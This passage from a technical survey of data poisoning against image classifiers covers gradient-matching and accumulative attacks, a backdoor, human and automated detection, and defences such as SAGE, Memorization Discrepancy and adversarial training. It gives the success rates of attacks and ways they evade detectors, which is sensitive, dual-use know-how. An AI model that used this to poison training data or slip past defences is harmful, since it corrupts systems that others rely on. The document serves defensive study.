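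No single image has to produce a suspicious gradient. Suppose that each altered image's gradient has a component of 0.1 in the useful direction and a component of length 1 in an unrelated direction that varies from image to image. The cosine between one image's gradient and the useful direction is about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. When the gradients of 500 images are summed, the useful components add up to 50, while the unrelated ones mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 22. The cosine between the sum and the useful direction is then 0.91, an angle of 24 degrees.

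Geiping and colleagues proved that ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss at every step if the steps are short enough and the training gradient keeps a positive inner product with the target gradient. Accumulative poisoning uses the same inner product, but here the attacker wants it to be positive. The condition may not hold throughout training, because the attacker aligns the gradients at only one set of parameters, those of a substitute model, and has to hope that the alignment carries over to all the parameters that the real model passes through. When Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training, it stayed positive in a poisoned model and turned negative in a clean one.

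The attack succeeded in 90% of trials with a ResNet-18 when it altered 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 by up to 16/255. The trials covered ten randomly chosen targets, with eight newly trained models for each. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded in 80% of trials when it altered 0.05% of the images by up to 8/255, but these trials covered only ten targets, with one trained model for each.

Such percentages understate the attacker's task. All the altered images come from one class, and an average ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the data. An attacker who alters 0.05% of ImageNet is therefore changing about half the images in one class, such as Labradors. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is a tenth of a class.

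The attack also succeeded less often when the attacker did not anticipate how the developer would train the model. If the developer used no random crops or flips, the attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10. If the developer used them and the attacker had not planned for them, success fell to 32.50%. When the attacker simulated random crops and flips during the search, success rose to 91.25%. An older method, which makes the altered images resemble the target in the features of one fixed network, succeeded in only 1.25% of trials, because a newly trained ResNet-18 learns different features.

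Poisoning also succeeds less often when the attacker guesses the wrong network. In a separate benchmark with 1% of the images altered by up to 8/255, perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded against 45% of ResNet-18 models but only 8% of VGG11 models. Computing them on six substitute networks of three different designs raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. In a test on Google's commercial training service, whose design the attacker did not know, perturbations of up to 32/255 caused one target to receive the wrong label in one of five runs.

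Testing the finished model on other images does not reveal the attack. Geiping and colleagues suppressed it by clipping the gradients and adding noise to them, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

### Easy and hard targets

An average over ten targets can hide large differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, repeated gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered. They took 100 pictures of planes, tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and trained eight models per attempt. The average success rate was 78.94%, close to the original result. But the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the picture-class pairs, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

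To predict which targets are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models labelled each test image correctly over all 40 epochs. The attack's success rate was 47.28% for planes that the models nearly always recognised and 93.83% for those they recognised least often. With a different network, VGG-13, attacks on one group of well-recognised images succeeded in only 9.4% of trials.

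Some of the high success on easy targets may come from mistakes that models make even without poisoning. Clean models misclassified one of the car pictures more than 97% of the time. Across all ten classes, they gave the label the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations.

Increasing the altered share of the training set from 1% to 5% raised the success rate on a small sample of hard targets only from 63.8% to 72.5%. Attacks on easy targets succeeded in 70% of trials with just 0.1% of the set, or 50 images, altered. The prediction did not always hold on TinyImageNet, a set with 200 classes, where well-recognised images were sometimes easier to attack than poorly recognised ones. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean data, the network's design and the training procedure, and they state no limit on pixel changes.

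The attack works, but less reliably than its average result suggests. An attacker who needs an error on one particular target may find that it is a hard one, but an attacker who would be satisfied with any error can use the same measurements to look for an easy target in advance.

### What feedback is worth

The largest drops in accuracy from slightly altered images occur without feedback. At 8/255, Fowl and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, while Pang and colleagues' largest single-step drop from altered images alone was 5.26 points. The difference is probably due to what the model had learned before the attack. The attack on the stream began only after a clean burn-in phase, and the experiments with pretrained models show how much a clean start can protect a model.

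Feedback seems to help most when the attacker controls little of the data. On a fixed set, altering 20% of the images lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' model by about half a point. On the stream, an attacker who altered 10% of each batch and kept improving the trigger batch lowered accuracy by 6.23 points in one update, though probably with a looser pixel limit. Feedback also lets the attacker decide which images appear together in a batch and when the damage appears. In gradient matching on CIFAR-10, the shuffled batches of 128 images contain an average of 1.3 altered images, so their effect can build up only over many updates.

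For an attacker who wants to cause general damage, altering every image matters much more than altering each one strongly. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, altering every image with a budget of 4/255 lowered accuracy by 54 points, while altering half the images with a budget of 8/255 lowered it by 2. These results differ greatly from the simplest linear model, in which the total push on the weights is the size of each change times the number of images altered, so halving either should have the same effect.

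A few altered images can be enough for a narrow goal, and a backdoor is the extreme case. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by at most 10/255. The trained model then gave the attacker's label to 95.72% of the test images that carried the backdoor pattern.

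## Can people or static detectors see the changes?

Papers on poisoning often describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but few test this on people. Pang and colleagues call changes of up to 16/255 "hardly perceptible" based on sample pictures. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks against machine-learning models and found that 27 used a pixel norm, such as the l-infinity norm, to define a small change. Half of the 27 used a pixel norm because other papers did. A fifth assumed without evidence that it matches human vision, and the rest gave no justification.

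### What people notice

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected about 30,000 judgements from computer science students on images altered by 20 published attacks. When an attack on a trained model needed a perturbation budget, the researchers set it to 8/255. The students saw ImageNet photographs at 200 × 200 pixels, and smaller images, such as those from CIFAR-10, at four times their original size.

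The most relevant attacks here spread faint noise over the whole image to fool a trained model. Students who saw the original next to the altered image noticed 62.0% of these changes and reported a difference in 5.23% of identical pairs. Other students, who saw three ordinary images from the same dataset instead of the original, flagged 49.4% of the altered images and 12.46% of the unaltered ones. With no reference images, students still flagged about half of the altered images or more, but their false alarm rate rose to 23.70%.

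An inspector of a data stream has no originals to compare with. Suppose inspectors nevertheless did as well as the students who had reference images, and 100 of 10,000 incoming images were altered. They would flag about 49 altered images and 1,230 clean ones, so only 4% of the flagged images would be altered. If the attacker altered every image, as in most of Pang and colleagues' runs, the same inspectors would flag about 49 images in every 100, instead of the 12 they would flag if the images were clean. They could then detect the change from a small sample, even though no single judgement would be reliable. At the students' median pace of about three seconds per image, one person would need around 90 hours to inspect all 100,000 images in an accumulative phase of 1,000 batches.

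Other studies disagree about how visible a change of 8/255 is. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. They spotted over 80% of the images altered by up to 8/255 and a majority of those altered by up to 4/255, but did badly at 1/255 and 2/255. They had seen examples beforehand, and each person judged five versions of each of ten pictures, which made comparison easier than it would be in practice.

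*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on models that interpret both images and text, reports much lower rates. People who knew they were looking for perturbations flagged 27.4% of the images altered by up to 8/255 and 42% of those altered by up to 16/255. In a second test, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all altered by up to 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of two others. Because all 40 images were altered, these percentages rank the attacks and are not detection rates, but they show that attacks with the same limit can differ greatly in how visible their changes are.

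Changes of 16/255 are easy to see next to the original. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people rated pairs of images from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (a visible and annoying difference). The average rating was below 2 for changes of up to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

The best evidence that people miss these changes comes from a test of professional annotators on CIFAR-10. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and gave each one 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The annotators caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when the labels were wrong, but missed over 86% when only the pixels had changed, compared with about 90% for picking 100 images at random. Across all the attacks, they also flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

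These studies differed too much in their attacks, image sizes and instructions to give one detection rate. All the participants knew to look for something wrong, so people who are not looking would probably notice less. None of the studies used images from an accumulative attack. Still, "imperceptible" is too strong for a budget of 8/255 and often wrong for 16/255.

### Why the pixel limit is a poor guide

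*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that a small norm of the pixel difference is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of both. A slight rotation changes many pixel values by a large amount, yet people hardly notice it. Removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small.

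Attacks with the same l-infinity limit can also differ in their average change per value. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a one-step attack with a limit of 8/255 changed values by 7.6 brightness steps on average, and projected gradient descent with the same limit changed them by 5.3. A third attack had no such limit and minimised the overall change instead. Its largest changes were bigger, but its average change was only 1.2 steps, and students noticed it in 23.3% of side-by-side comparisons.

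When the students had reference images, the average change was a good predictor of which noise attacks they would notice, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The largest change barely predicted this (0.05), but that figure probably understates the importance of the budget, because most of the attacks had the same budget. Noise is also harder to see in a busy photograph than against a clear sky or a white wall.

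Researchers have trained networks to measure image similarity more as people perceive it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that these measures agree with human judgement better than pixel norms do, but that an attacker can change their results with small perturbations that don't change people's judgements. A defender who replaces the pixel limit with such a measure therefore gives the attacker another model to fool.

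### Four static detectors

Pang and colleagues also tested four static detectors on their CIFAR-10 stream. These detectors compare an image's features, the intermediate numbers a network computes from it, with the features of clean training images. They give outliers a low score.

Kernel density measures how close an image is to stored examples. The similarity of two lists of features, z₁ and z₂, is

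exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖² / σ²).

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists are identical, 0.37 when they are a distance σ apart and 0.02 when they are 2σ apart. Pang and colleagues stored 1,000 correctly classified images per class and set σ to 0.01.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the distance from an image takes in four times as many stored images, the data around it are roughly two-dimensional, while eight times as many would make them roughly three-dimensional. A high value suggests that the image lies away from where clean images gather. The detector calculated this value from the 600 nearest of 10,000 stored images and negated it, so that a low score again means an outlier.

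The other two detectors fit a statistical model to clean data and score each image by its likelihood under that model. Gaussian discriminant analysis fits a normal distribution to each class, while a Gaussian mixture combines several normal distributions that need not correspond to the classes.

All four scores should fall as the budget grows, because larger changes can move the features further from those of clean images. Pang and colleagues plotted the scores for budgets up to 0.1 and found that accumulative samples looked less like outliers than samples from a direct attack on one batch. This may be because the attackers have different objectives. The direct attacker has to do all the harm with one batch, whereas the accumulative attacker also tries to match the clean gradient, which favours images that affect the model in much the same way as unaltered ones.

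The comparison does not show how many accumulative samples the detectors would catch, because Pang and colleagues give no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. The average scores alone are not enough to work this out, because the detection rate also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean images. The detector then catches 26% of the altered images if the averages are one standard deviation apart, and 91% if they are three standard deviations apart. The attacker also did not try to evade these detectors, and the samples of an attacker who did might score even closer to clean data.

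Static tests have also done badly elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues used each of five automatic filters on CIFAR-10 to select the 100 images in the attacked class that were most likely to be clean. A tenth of that class was poisoned, so random choice would give 90 clean images on average. Against an attack that makes training images resemble the target in a network's features, the best filter selected about 92 clean images. Against a backdoor attack with correct labels, the number ranged from 94 to none. The filter that selected no clean images ranked images by their distance from a typical image reconstructed from the trained model. Its ranking was informative but reversed, so a defender who didn't already know which images were poisoned would have mistaken poisoned images for clean ones.

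### Perturbations that give away the class

A whole training set can look suspicious even when no single image does. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the perturbations from several attacks on fixed training sets and trained simple models to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. The table shows how many of their CIFAR-10 training examples these models classified correctly.

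| Training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Noise that lowers the loss | 100% | 100% |
| Noise towards any wrong class | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Noise towards one chosen class | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues' method produced the noise in the second row, and Fowl and colleagues' method produced the noise in the last two. Both methods make a separate perturbation for each image, but the perturbations within a class are so similar that a linear classifier can separate the classes almost completely. The same classifier correctly classified only half of the clean images, so its number of weights alone doesn't explain its success on the noise.

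Yu and colleagues then showed that this shared structure is enough to harm models. They drew random points around a different centre for each class, turned the points into faint image patterns and added them to the training images. These patterns did about as much harm as optimised ones. Making them for ImageNet took seconds, whereas earlier attacks needed dozens of hours.

A defender cannot repeat the test in the table without the original images. The defender could instead fit a linear classifier to the incoming images and check whether its accuracy is much higher than normal for such pictures. But the classifier would have to find a pattern of at most 8 brightness steps among the much larger differences between the pictures. Yu and colleagues' percentages are for the perturbations alone, so we cannot infer from them how often this would work.

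The result also covers only attacks that alter a whole fixed training set. In an accumulative attack, the useful direction for a perturbation changes as the model changes, so a pattern that marks a class in one batch may not mark it a few hundred batches later. In gradient matching, the altered images are too few, and their labels too similar, for a test of class structure to help much.

### Two recent detectors and their false alarms

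Smutny (2025) tried to find altered images with the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, the part that learns to tell real images from artificial ones made by the network's generator. Smutny trained a separate discriminator for each MNIST digit on 1,000 clean images, then tested it on 2,000 other images of that digit, half of them altered.

The discriminators caught every altered image once the perturbation reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit, but were weak below 0.10. These are large changes, since 0.2 is 51 brightness steps and even 0.10 exceeds the usual 16/255. The false-alarm rate appears only in charts, but it was probably high, because Smutny flagged every image that scored below the average for clean images. If clean scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the clean images would be flagged. Smutny considers false alarms a minor problem, since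 a person can review the flagged images, and recommends the discriminators only as a first check alongside other methods.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start instead from a few images that an expert has verified. On CIFAR-10, they used two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every image into a list of features. The detector then gives each unverified image *i* the score

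Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ cᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ cᵢⱼ),

where *j* runs over the 22 verified images, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and cᵢⱼ is the cosine between the two images' features. The number τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. An image that is equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or 0.09. If τ is 13 and the cosine is 0.6 with both poisoned images and 0.3 with every clean one, the score is 0.83. The defender removes all images that score 0.5 or more.

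The table compares this detector with three others against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, where the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images by up to 16/255. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from that of most images similar to it, and EPIC removes images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. META-SIFT, Zeng and colleagues' method, looks for images that a model trained on the rest of the set predicts badly. It was built to find a small clean subset, so a test that removes its 1,000 lowest-ranked images may understate its performance.

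| Detector | Altered images found | Clean images removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% |
| SAGE | 96% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 8% | 0.4% | 10% |
| META-SIFT | 10% | 1.9% | 40% |
| EPIC | 12% | 41% | 5% |

SAGE was the only method to find most of the altered images. Across three targeted attacks and perturbation budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255, it found an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 altered images and removed only 0.6% to 1% of the clean ones. Clean images still made up 35% to 51% of everything it removed because they were far more common. Deep k-NN and EPIC stopped most of the attacks despite missing most of the altered images, so the share of altered images found doesn't fully measure protection. Each success rate is based on 20 trials, so a single trial accounts for 5 percentage points.

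All four defended models in the table were also about 4 to 7 points less accurate than the undefended one. Lost data is unlikely to be the main reason, because Deep k-NN removed only about 225 images and accuracy still fell by almost 5 points.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 altered images, although this lowered attack success from 30% to 10%. One backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 46% of the time even with SAGE. When the verified clean images did not cover the classes evenly, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

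The larger difficulty is finding the two poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues' annotators missed most images of this kind, and a wrong verdict can badly weaken a detector. In another of their tests, a detector that learns from 100 trusted images caught 99.95% of the poisoned samples, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a poisoned image among its supposedly clean ones. They also did not test adaptive attackers, who could make their altered images less similar to one another, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. An accumulative attacker's images might become less similar unintentionally, since the perturbations follow a changing model.

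### The trade-off between damage and detectability

An attacker can often do the same damage with a few large changes or many small ones. In the earlier example of a model that learns the average of a number with standard deviation 1, adding 5 to 1% of the samples moves the average by 0.05, and so does adding 0.05 to all of them. A filter that removes every sample more than 3 above the clean mean catches 98% of the large changes. It removes only 0.16% of the slightly changed samples, compared with 0.13% of clean ones, so it leaves almost all of the second attack in place. However, the second attack requires control of the whole set, and changing every sample makes it easiest to detect with a pooled test.

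Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied this trade-off in models that predict a number, such as the price of a house or the interest rate on a loan. Their attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data and maximises

α × (damage) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection).

With α = 1, only the damage counts, while a small α favours examples close to what a clean model would predict. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in place.

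Lowering α reduced the damage to an undefended model, but the subtler examples got past the defences. With α = 0.1, most defences left the model with a larger error than no defence. Many defences remove the examples that the trained model predicts worst. Once enough poison has shifted the model's predictions towards the poisoned examples, clean examples can have larger errors than poisoned ones, and the defence then removes the wrong data. In one artificial case, this began when poison made up about 24% of the data, even though the defender knew exactly how many examples to remove.

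Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that fits a model to predict a range of plausible values for each example and rejects examples outside that range. The range widens when the data are inconsistent, which keeps the defence from rejecting too many clean examples. The defender doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned. BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and about as well as them when less was. It still made some neural networks perform worse than they did with no defence, and it doesn't remove poisoned examples that fall inside the range.

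These attackers could change the labels as well as the inputs, so the percentages do not carry over to correctly labelled images. Images do involve the same trade-off, however. Raising the budget made Pang and colleagues' altered images more damaging, but the studies of human vision suggest it also makes the changes easier to see. Liu and colleagues found that people noticed 70% to 80% of the images from backdoor attacks based on faint noise, a higher share than for noise meant to fool a finished model. They attribute the difference to the stronger noise needed for a model to learn a backdoor.

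Limiting the size of each perturbation hides the change to a single image, though not reliably when the limit is 8/255. A defender who measures the right property can still detect structure that many images share. In several attacks on fixed datasets, this structure is a pattern that indicates the image's class. In an accumulative attack, it is an effect on the current model's gradient, which a static detector may miss.

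## Comparing the model with its earlier versions

An accumulative attacker computes each pixel change from the model's current parameters. Training programs commonly save checkpoints, and the changes fit those older parameters less closely. Zhu and colleagues based a detection measure and a defence on that difference.

### One image, two models

The linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images from earlier, whose weights all have the same size, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that the current model and an older checkpoint both give a picture of class +1 a score of 2, and that a quarter of the weights have changed sign since the checkpoint. As before, a perturbation of 16/255 aligned against the current weights lowers the current model's score to 0.07. In the older model, the perturbation raises the score through the pixels whose weights have since changed sign, so the score falls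 only half as far, to 1.04. The current model then gives class +1 a probability of 52%, and the older one 74%.

A defender who sees only the 52% cannot tell whether the picture was altered or is just hard to classify. But both models would probably give similar answers for an unaltered picture that is hard to classify, so the difference between their answers is a clue that this one was altered.

Zhu and colleagues call the size of this disagreement Memorization Discrepancy. Write f(x; θ) for the list of class probabilities that a model with parameters θ gives to an image x. If x̂ is an image that the attacker has altered using the current parameters θₜ, its discrepancy is

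D( f(x̂; θₜ₋ₖ), f(x̂; θₜ) ),

where θₜ₋ₖ are the parameters from *k* epochs earlier. In most of the experiments, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities *p* and *q* are:

D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The discrepancy is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. In the example, it is 0.74 log(0.74/0.52) + 0.26 log(0.26/0.48), or about 0.10. The unaltered image scores 0 because both models give it 88%. A defender can calculate the discrepancy for any incoming image without its label or its unaltered original.

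Swapping *p* and *q* changes the value somewhat. Zhu and colleagues' definition puts the older model first, while their defence algorithm puts the current one first. The choice of measure probably matters little, since they saw a similar pattern with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has the same value in either order.

They tested the idea on a simulated CIFAR-10 stream. Clean and altered images were hard to tell apart when they compared the model's outputs with those from one epoch earlier, which they treat as practically the same model. Comparing with a checkpoint from 20 epochs earlier separated the images much better. They also tested clean and altered copies of the same images and confirmed that an alteration changed the current model's output more than the older model's.

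### How far back to look

The table gives the average discrepancy on CIFAR-10 for two kinds of network.

| Epochs back | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, clean | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 2.46 |
| ResNet, poisoned | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 4.02 | 4.10 |
| VGG-11, clean | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.98 | 5.70 |
| VGG-11, poisoned | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 3.65 | 14.54 |

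With the ResNet, the average discrepancy for poisoned images was 1.7 times the clean value at 8 epochs back, 3.4 times at 20 and 5.5 times at 28. At 36 epochs back the ratio was down to 1.7 again, presumably because a barely trained model also differs from the current one on clean images. The discrepancy generally rises with distance, but not as steadily as Zhu and colleagues describe. The ResNet's average for poisoned images fell from 4.02 at 28 epochs back to 2.64 at 32.

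The VGG-11 results are less favourable. Poisoned images scored lower than clean ones at 4, 12, 16, 20 and 24 epochs back, and scored clearly higher only at 28 or more. A third, smaller network gave poisoned images higher scores at every distance.

One possible explanation is that an alteration can hide the effect of learning. Suppose training has raised the probability of the correct class for a clean picture from 60% to 80%. An alteration then lowers the current model's probability by 20 points and the older model's by 5, leaving 60% and 55%. It has affected the current model more, as expected, yet the discrepancy drops from 0.10 to 0.005. The measure works only if the attacker's effect on the output is large compared with that of what the model has learned since the checkpoint, or changes the output in a different direction.

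For their main experiments with a ResNet-18, Zhu and colleagues used a checkpoint from epoch 20 of a 40-epoch burn-in phase. Judging by the averages, the same choice with a VGG-11 would have made clean images look slightly more suspicious than poisoned ones.

They made more plots of these trends using Fowl and colleagues' method, which searches for image changes that make the current model misclassify. An accumulative attacker instead searches for changes that produce a useful gradient, and the resulting images may change the current model's answers less. Those plots are therefore weaker evidence about accumulative poisoning than they appear.

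A model's predictions can also differ from those of its earlier versions on pictures that are merely unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues tested a model trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers from SVHN and with CIFAR-10 pictures altered by up to 0.064, or about 16 brightness steps. When they compared the model with older checkpoints, the discrepancy rose more for the altered pictures than for the house numbers. They add that house numbers are easier to filter out anyway because they look so different. A harder test would use pictures of the same ten classes from a new camera. A service would want to keep those pictures and train on them, and that training would also make the model differ from its checkpoint.

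### What the theorem establishes

Zhu and colleagues support the measure with a theorem. Let x̂ₜ be an image altered using the current model, x̂ₜ₋ₖ the same image altered using the older one, and *x* the clean original. According to the theorem, there is a period of training in which

D( f(x̂ₜ; θₜ), f(x̂ₜ₋ₖ; θₜ₋ₖ) ) − D( f(x; θₜ), f(x; θₜ₋ₖ) ) ∝ L(S; θₜ₋ₖ) − L(S; θₜ).

The right-hand side is the fall in the loss on clean data S between the two versions. The more the model has improved, the further apart poisoned and clean images should be.

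The proof begins by assuming something close to this. It takes the attacker's effect on the current output, D( f(x̂ₜ; θₜ), f(x; θₜ) ), to be proportional to L_max − L(S; θₜ), where L_max is the clean loss the attacker hopes to reach. The attacker must therefore change the output more when the model is better. Subtracting the expressions for the two versions cancels L_max and directly gives the right-hand side of the theorem.

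The left-hand side compares images within each model and still has to be rearranged to compare models for each image. This works for ordinary differences, since (*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*) equals (*a* − *c*) − (*b* − *d*), but divergences do not follow that rule. In the example where the clean picture went from 60% to 80%, the alteration's effect on the current model exceeds its effect on the older one by 0.10. Rearranging the terms as in the theorem gives about −0.09, which has the wrong sign.

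The theorem also concerns two altered images, one made for each model, so it does not cover Memorization Discrepancy, which feeds a single image to both. Using a single image is sensible in practice because a defender has only the image that arrived.

It is safer to treat the result as a rule of thumb with some empirical support. In a CIFAR-10 run, Zhu and colleagues found the two sides roughly proportional for checkpoints between epochs 5 and 40, but not for earlier ones. They attributed the exception to unstable training. If the rule holds, the measure should perform worst on a model that has stopped improving, unless the defender has kept a checkpoint from much earlier.

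### Adversarial training as a defence against poisoning

Zhu and colleagues' defence adapts adversarial training, an older method that trains a model on images altered in the most harmful way permitted. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) showed why this method can protect a model against slightly altered training images.

The argument is short. If the attacker moved a pixel value from 120 to 128, a defender who considers every value within 8 steps of 128 also considers 120. The same holds for all the pixels together, so the original image is always among the candidates. The worst loss among the candidates can't be lower than the loss on the original. Averaged over the data, this gives

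loss on original data ≤ adversarial loss on altered data,

for any classifier and any perturbation within the budget. A defender who makes the right-hand side small has made the left-hand side small too, without ever seeing a clean image.

The defender's budget has to be at least as large as the attacker's. Otherwise the original may lie outside the search, and the guarantee no longer holds. Raising the budget above the attacker's keeps the guarantee but makes it looser.

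Tao and colleagues use a simple model of the data to illustrate how this protection can reduce accuracy. Each example has one strong feature, which averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and many faint ones, which average +0.01 or −0.01. All of them have a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 faint features, the best classifier for clean data is right 92% of the time, because the faint features together carry as much information as the strong one. An attacker who moves each faint feature by 0.02 towards the other class reverses the sign of its average. The best classifier for the altered data is then right on only 50% of clean examples. A linear classifier that guards against changes of 0.02 ignores the faint features and is right 84% of the time, whether or not there was an attack. If there was none, the defender has lost 8 percentage points of accuracy.

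The experiments show a similar tradeoff between resistance to poisoning and accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, six attacks on the whole training set lowered the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 to between 9% and 61%. Adversarial training kept accuracy between 83% and 87% under all six attacks, but lowered it from 94.62% to 85.18% on clean data. Adding random noise during training was a poor substitute, leaving accuracy under attack between 11% and 63%.

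The inequality does not guarantee that training will make the adversarial loss small, and later attacks try to prevent it from doing so. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes an attack that gives images from different classes shared features, which makes them hard for a model to separate even when its training budget matches the attacker's. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) reports that small perturbations can hinder adversarial training at the usual budget and suggests a budget up to twice as large. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) successfully adapts adversarial training to defend image classifiers against several kinds of poisoning other than availability attacks.

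Tao and colleagues assume that the training program shuffles its data, and they leave for later research attacks that exploit the order of a stream. The inequality still holds for any single batch of altered images, but it does not predict the result of a long series of updates.

### Correcting suspicious images

Adversarial training treats every image as if someone had altered it. Zhu and colleagues wanted to treat only the suspicious ones, and called their method Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction. For each image in an incoming batch, the training program

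1. calculates the discrepancy between the current model and one saved checkpoint;
2. leaves the image alone if the discrepancy is at or below a threshold *P*;
3. otherwise moves the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the given label, staying within ε of the image as it arrived;
4. repeats the check and the step until the discrepancy is no longer above *P* or a maximum number of steps is reached.

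The model then trains on the resulting batch. The method discards no images, so a false alarm changes a clean image unnecessarily but does not remove it.

Step 3 lowers the loss, while adversarial training raises it, so Tao and colleagues' inequality does not apply to the method. This difference also makes it hard to understand Zhu and colleagues' remark that a very low threshold makes their method behave like adversarial training. The steps do not restore the original picture either, because the program has no access to it.

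The protection more likely arises because an image with a lower loss changes the model less, which is also how Huang and colleagues' noise slows learning. If so, sample correction resembles gradient clipping applied to selected images.

The threshold has to rise over time, because the checkpoint stays fixed while the model moves away from it. Zhu and colleagues used

*P* = μ + τ*m*,

where *m* is the number of the batch, and they estimated μ and τ from clean data in the burn-in phase. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, μ was 0.5 and τ was 0.02. CIFAR-100 needed much higher values, 1.7 and 0.1.

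A straight line fits the discrepancy only crudely. Over 11 clean batches of CIFAR-10, the average discrepancy rose from 0.29 to 0.78, while the threshold rose only from 0.52 to 0.72 and so ended too low. On a long stream, the threshold would become too high. After 1,000 batches, the length of Pang and colleagues' accumulative phase, the same formula gives a threshold of 20.5, but no average for the ResNet in the table above exceeds 4.1. A defender would have to re-estimate the threshold periodically, using data known to be clean.

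Setting the starting value of μ too high does more harm than setting it too low. Under attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy at the fourth batch was about 81% for values from 0.1 to 0.5, but 66.5% for 0.8. On clean data, accuracy at the eighth batch was 85.7% with a value of 0.1 and 87.1% with 0.5. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose a good value, though it is not far from values that fail.

The threshold also has to suit the checkpoint. With a checkpoint from epoch 30 and the threshold meant for epoch 20, accuracy after the attack was 63.6% instead of 77.3%. A more recent checkpoint disagrees less with the current model, so more poisoned images stay below the threshold. Adjusting the threshold brought accuracy back to 76.8%. With a checkpoint from epoch 10, the threshold meant for epoch 20 still worked.

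Even with well-chosen settings, the method corrects many clean images. In a run of 50 clean batches, the correction condition was met in 28% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100. In a separate test, a high threshold let 87.5% of poisoned examples past the check, with model accuracy at 87.1%. A medium threshold let through 37.5%, with accuracy at 83.7%, and a low one let through 12.5%, with accuracy at 80.8%. The three pass rates are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few examples.

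### How the defences compare

Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack on three datasets, using altered images and a ResNet-18. Before the attack, the models' accuracy was 86.3% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on SVHN and 59.0% on CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy after 100 more clean batches and, separately, after an attack that ends with the trigger batch.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean | Attacked | SVHN: clean | Attacked | CIFAR-100: clean | Attacked |
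|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 50.4% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 32.6% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 75.1% | 94.5% | 88.3% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 75.3% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 49.5% | 44.4% |
| Sample correction | 84.7% | 77.3% | 94.7% | 88.8% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

All three defences prevented most of the damage. Sample correction performed best under attack on every dataset, but only its lead of about two points on CIFAR-10 is convincing. On SVHN it beat adversarial training by 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100 its lead was 1.0 point, less than the 1.4-point standard deviation of its results between runs.

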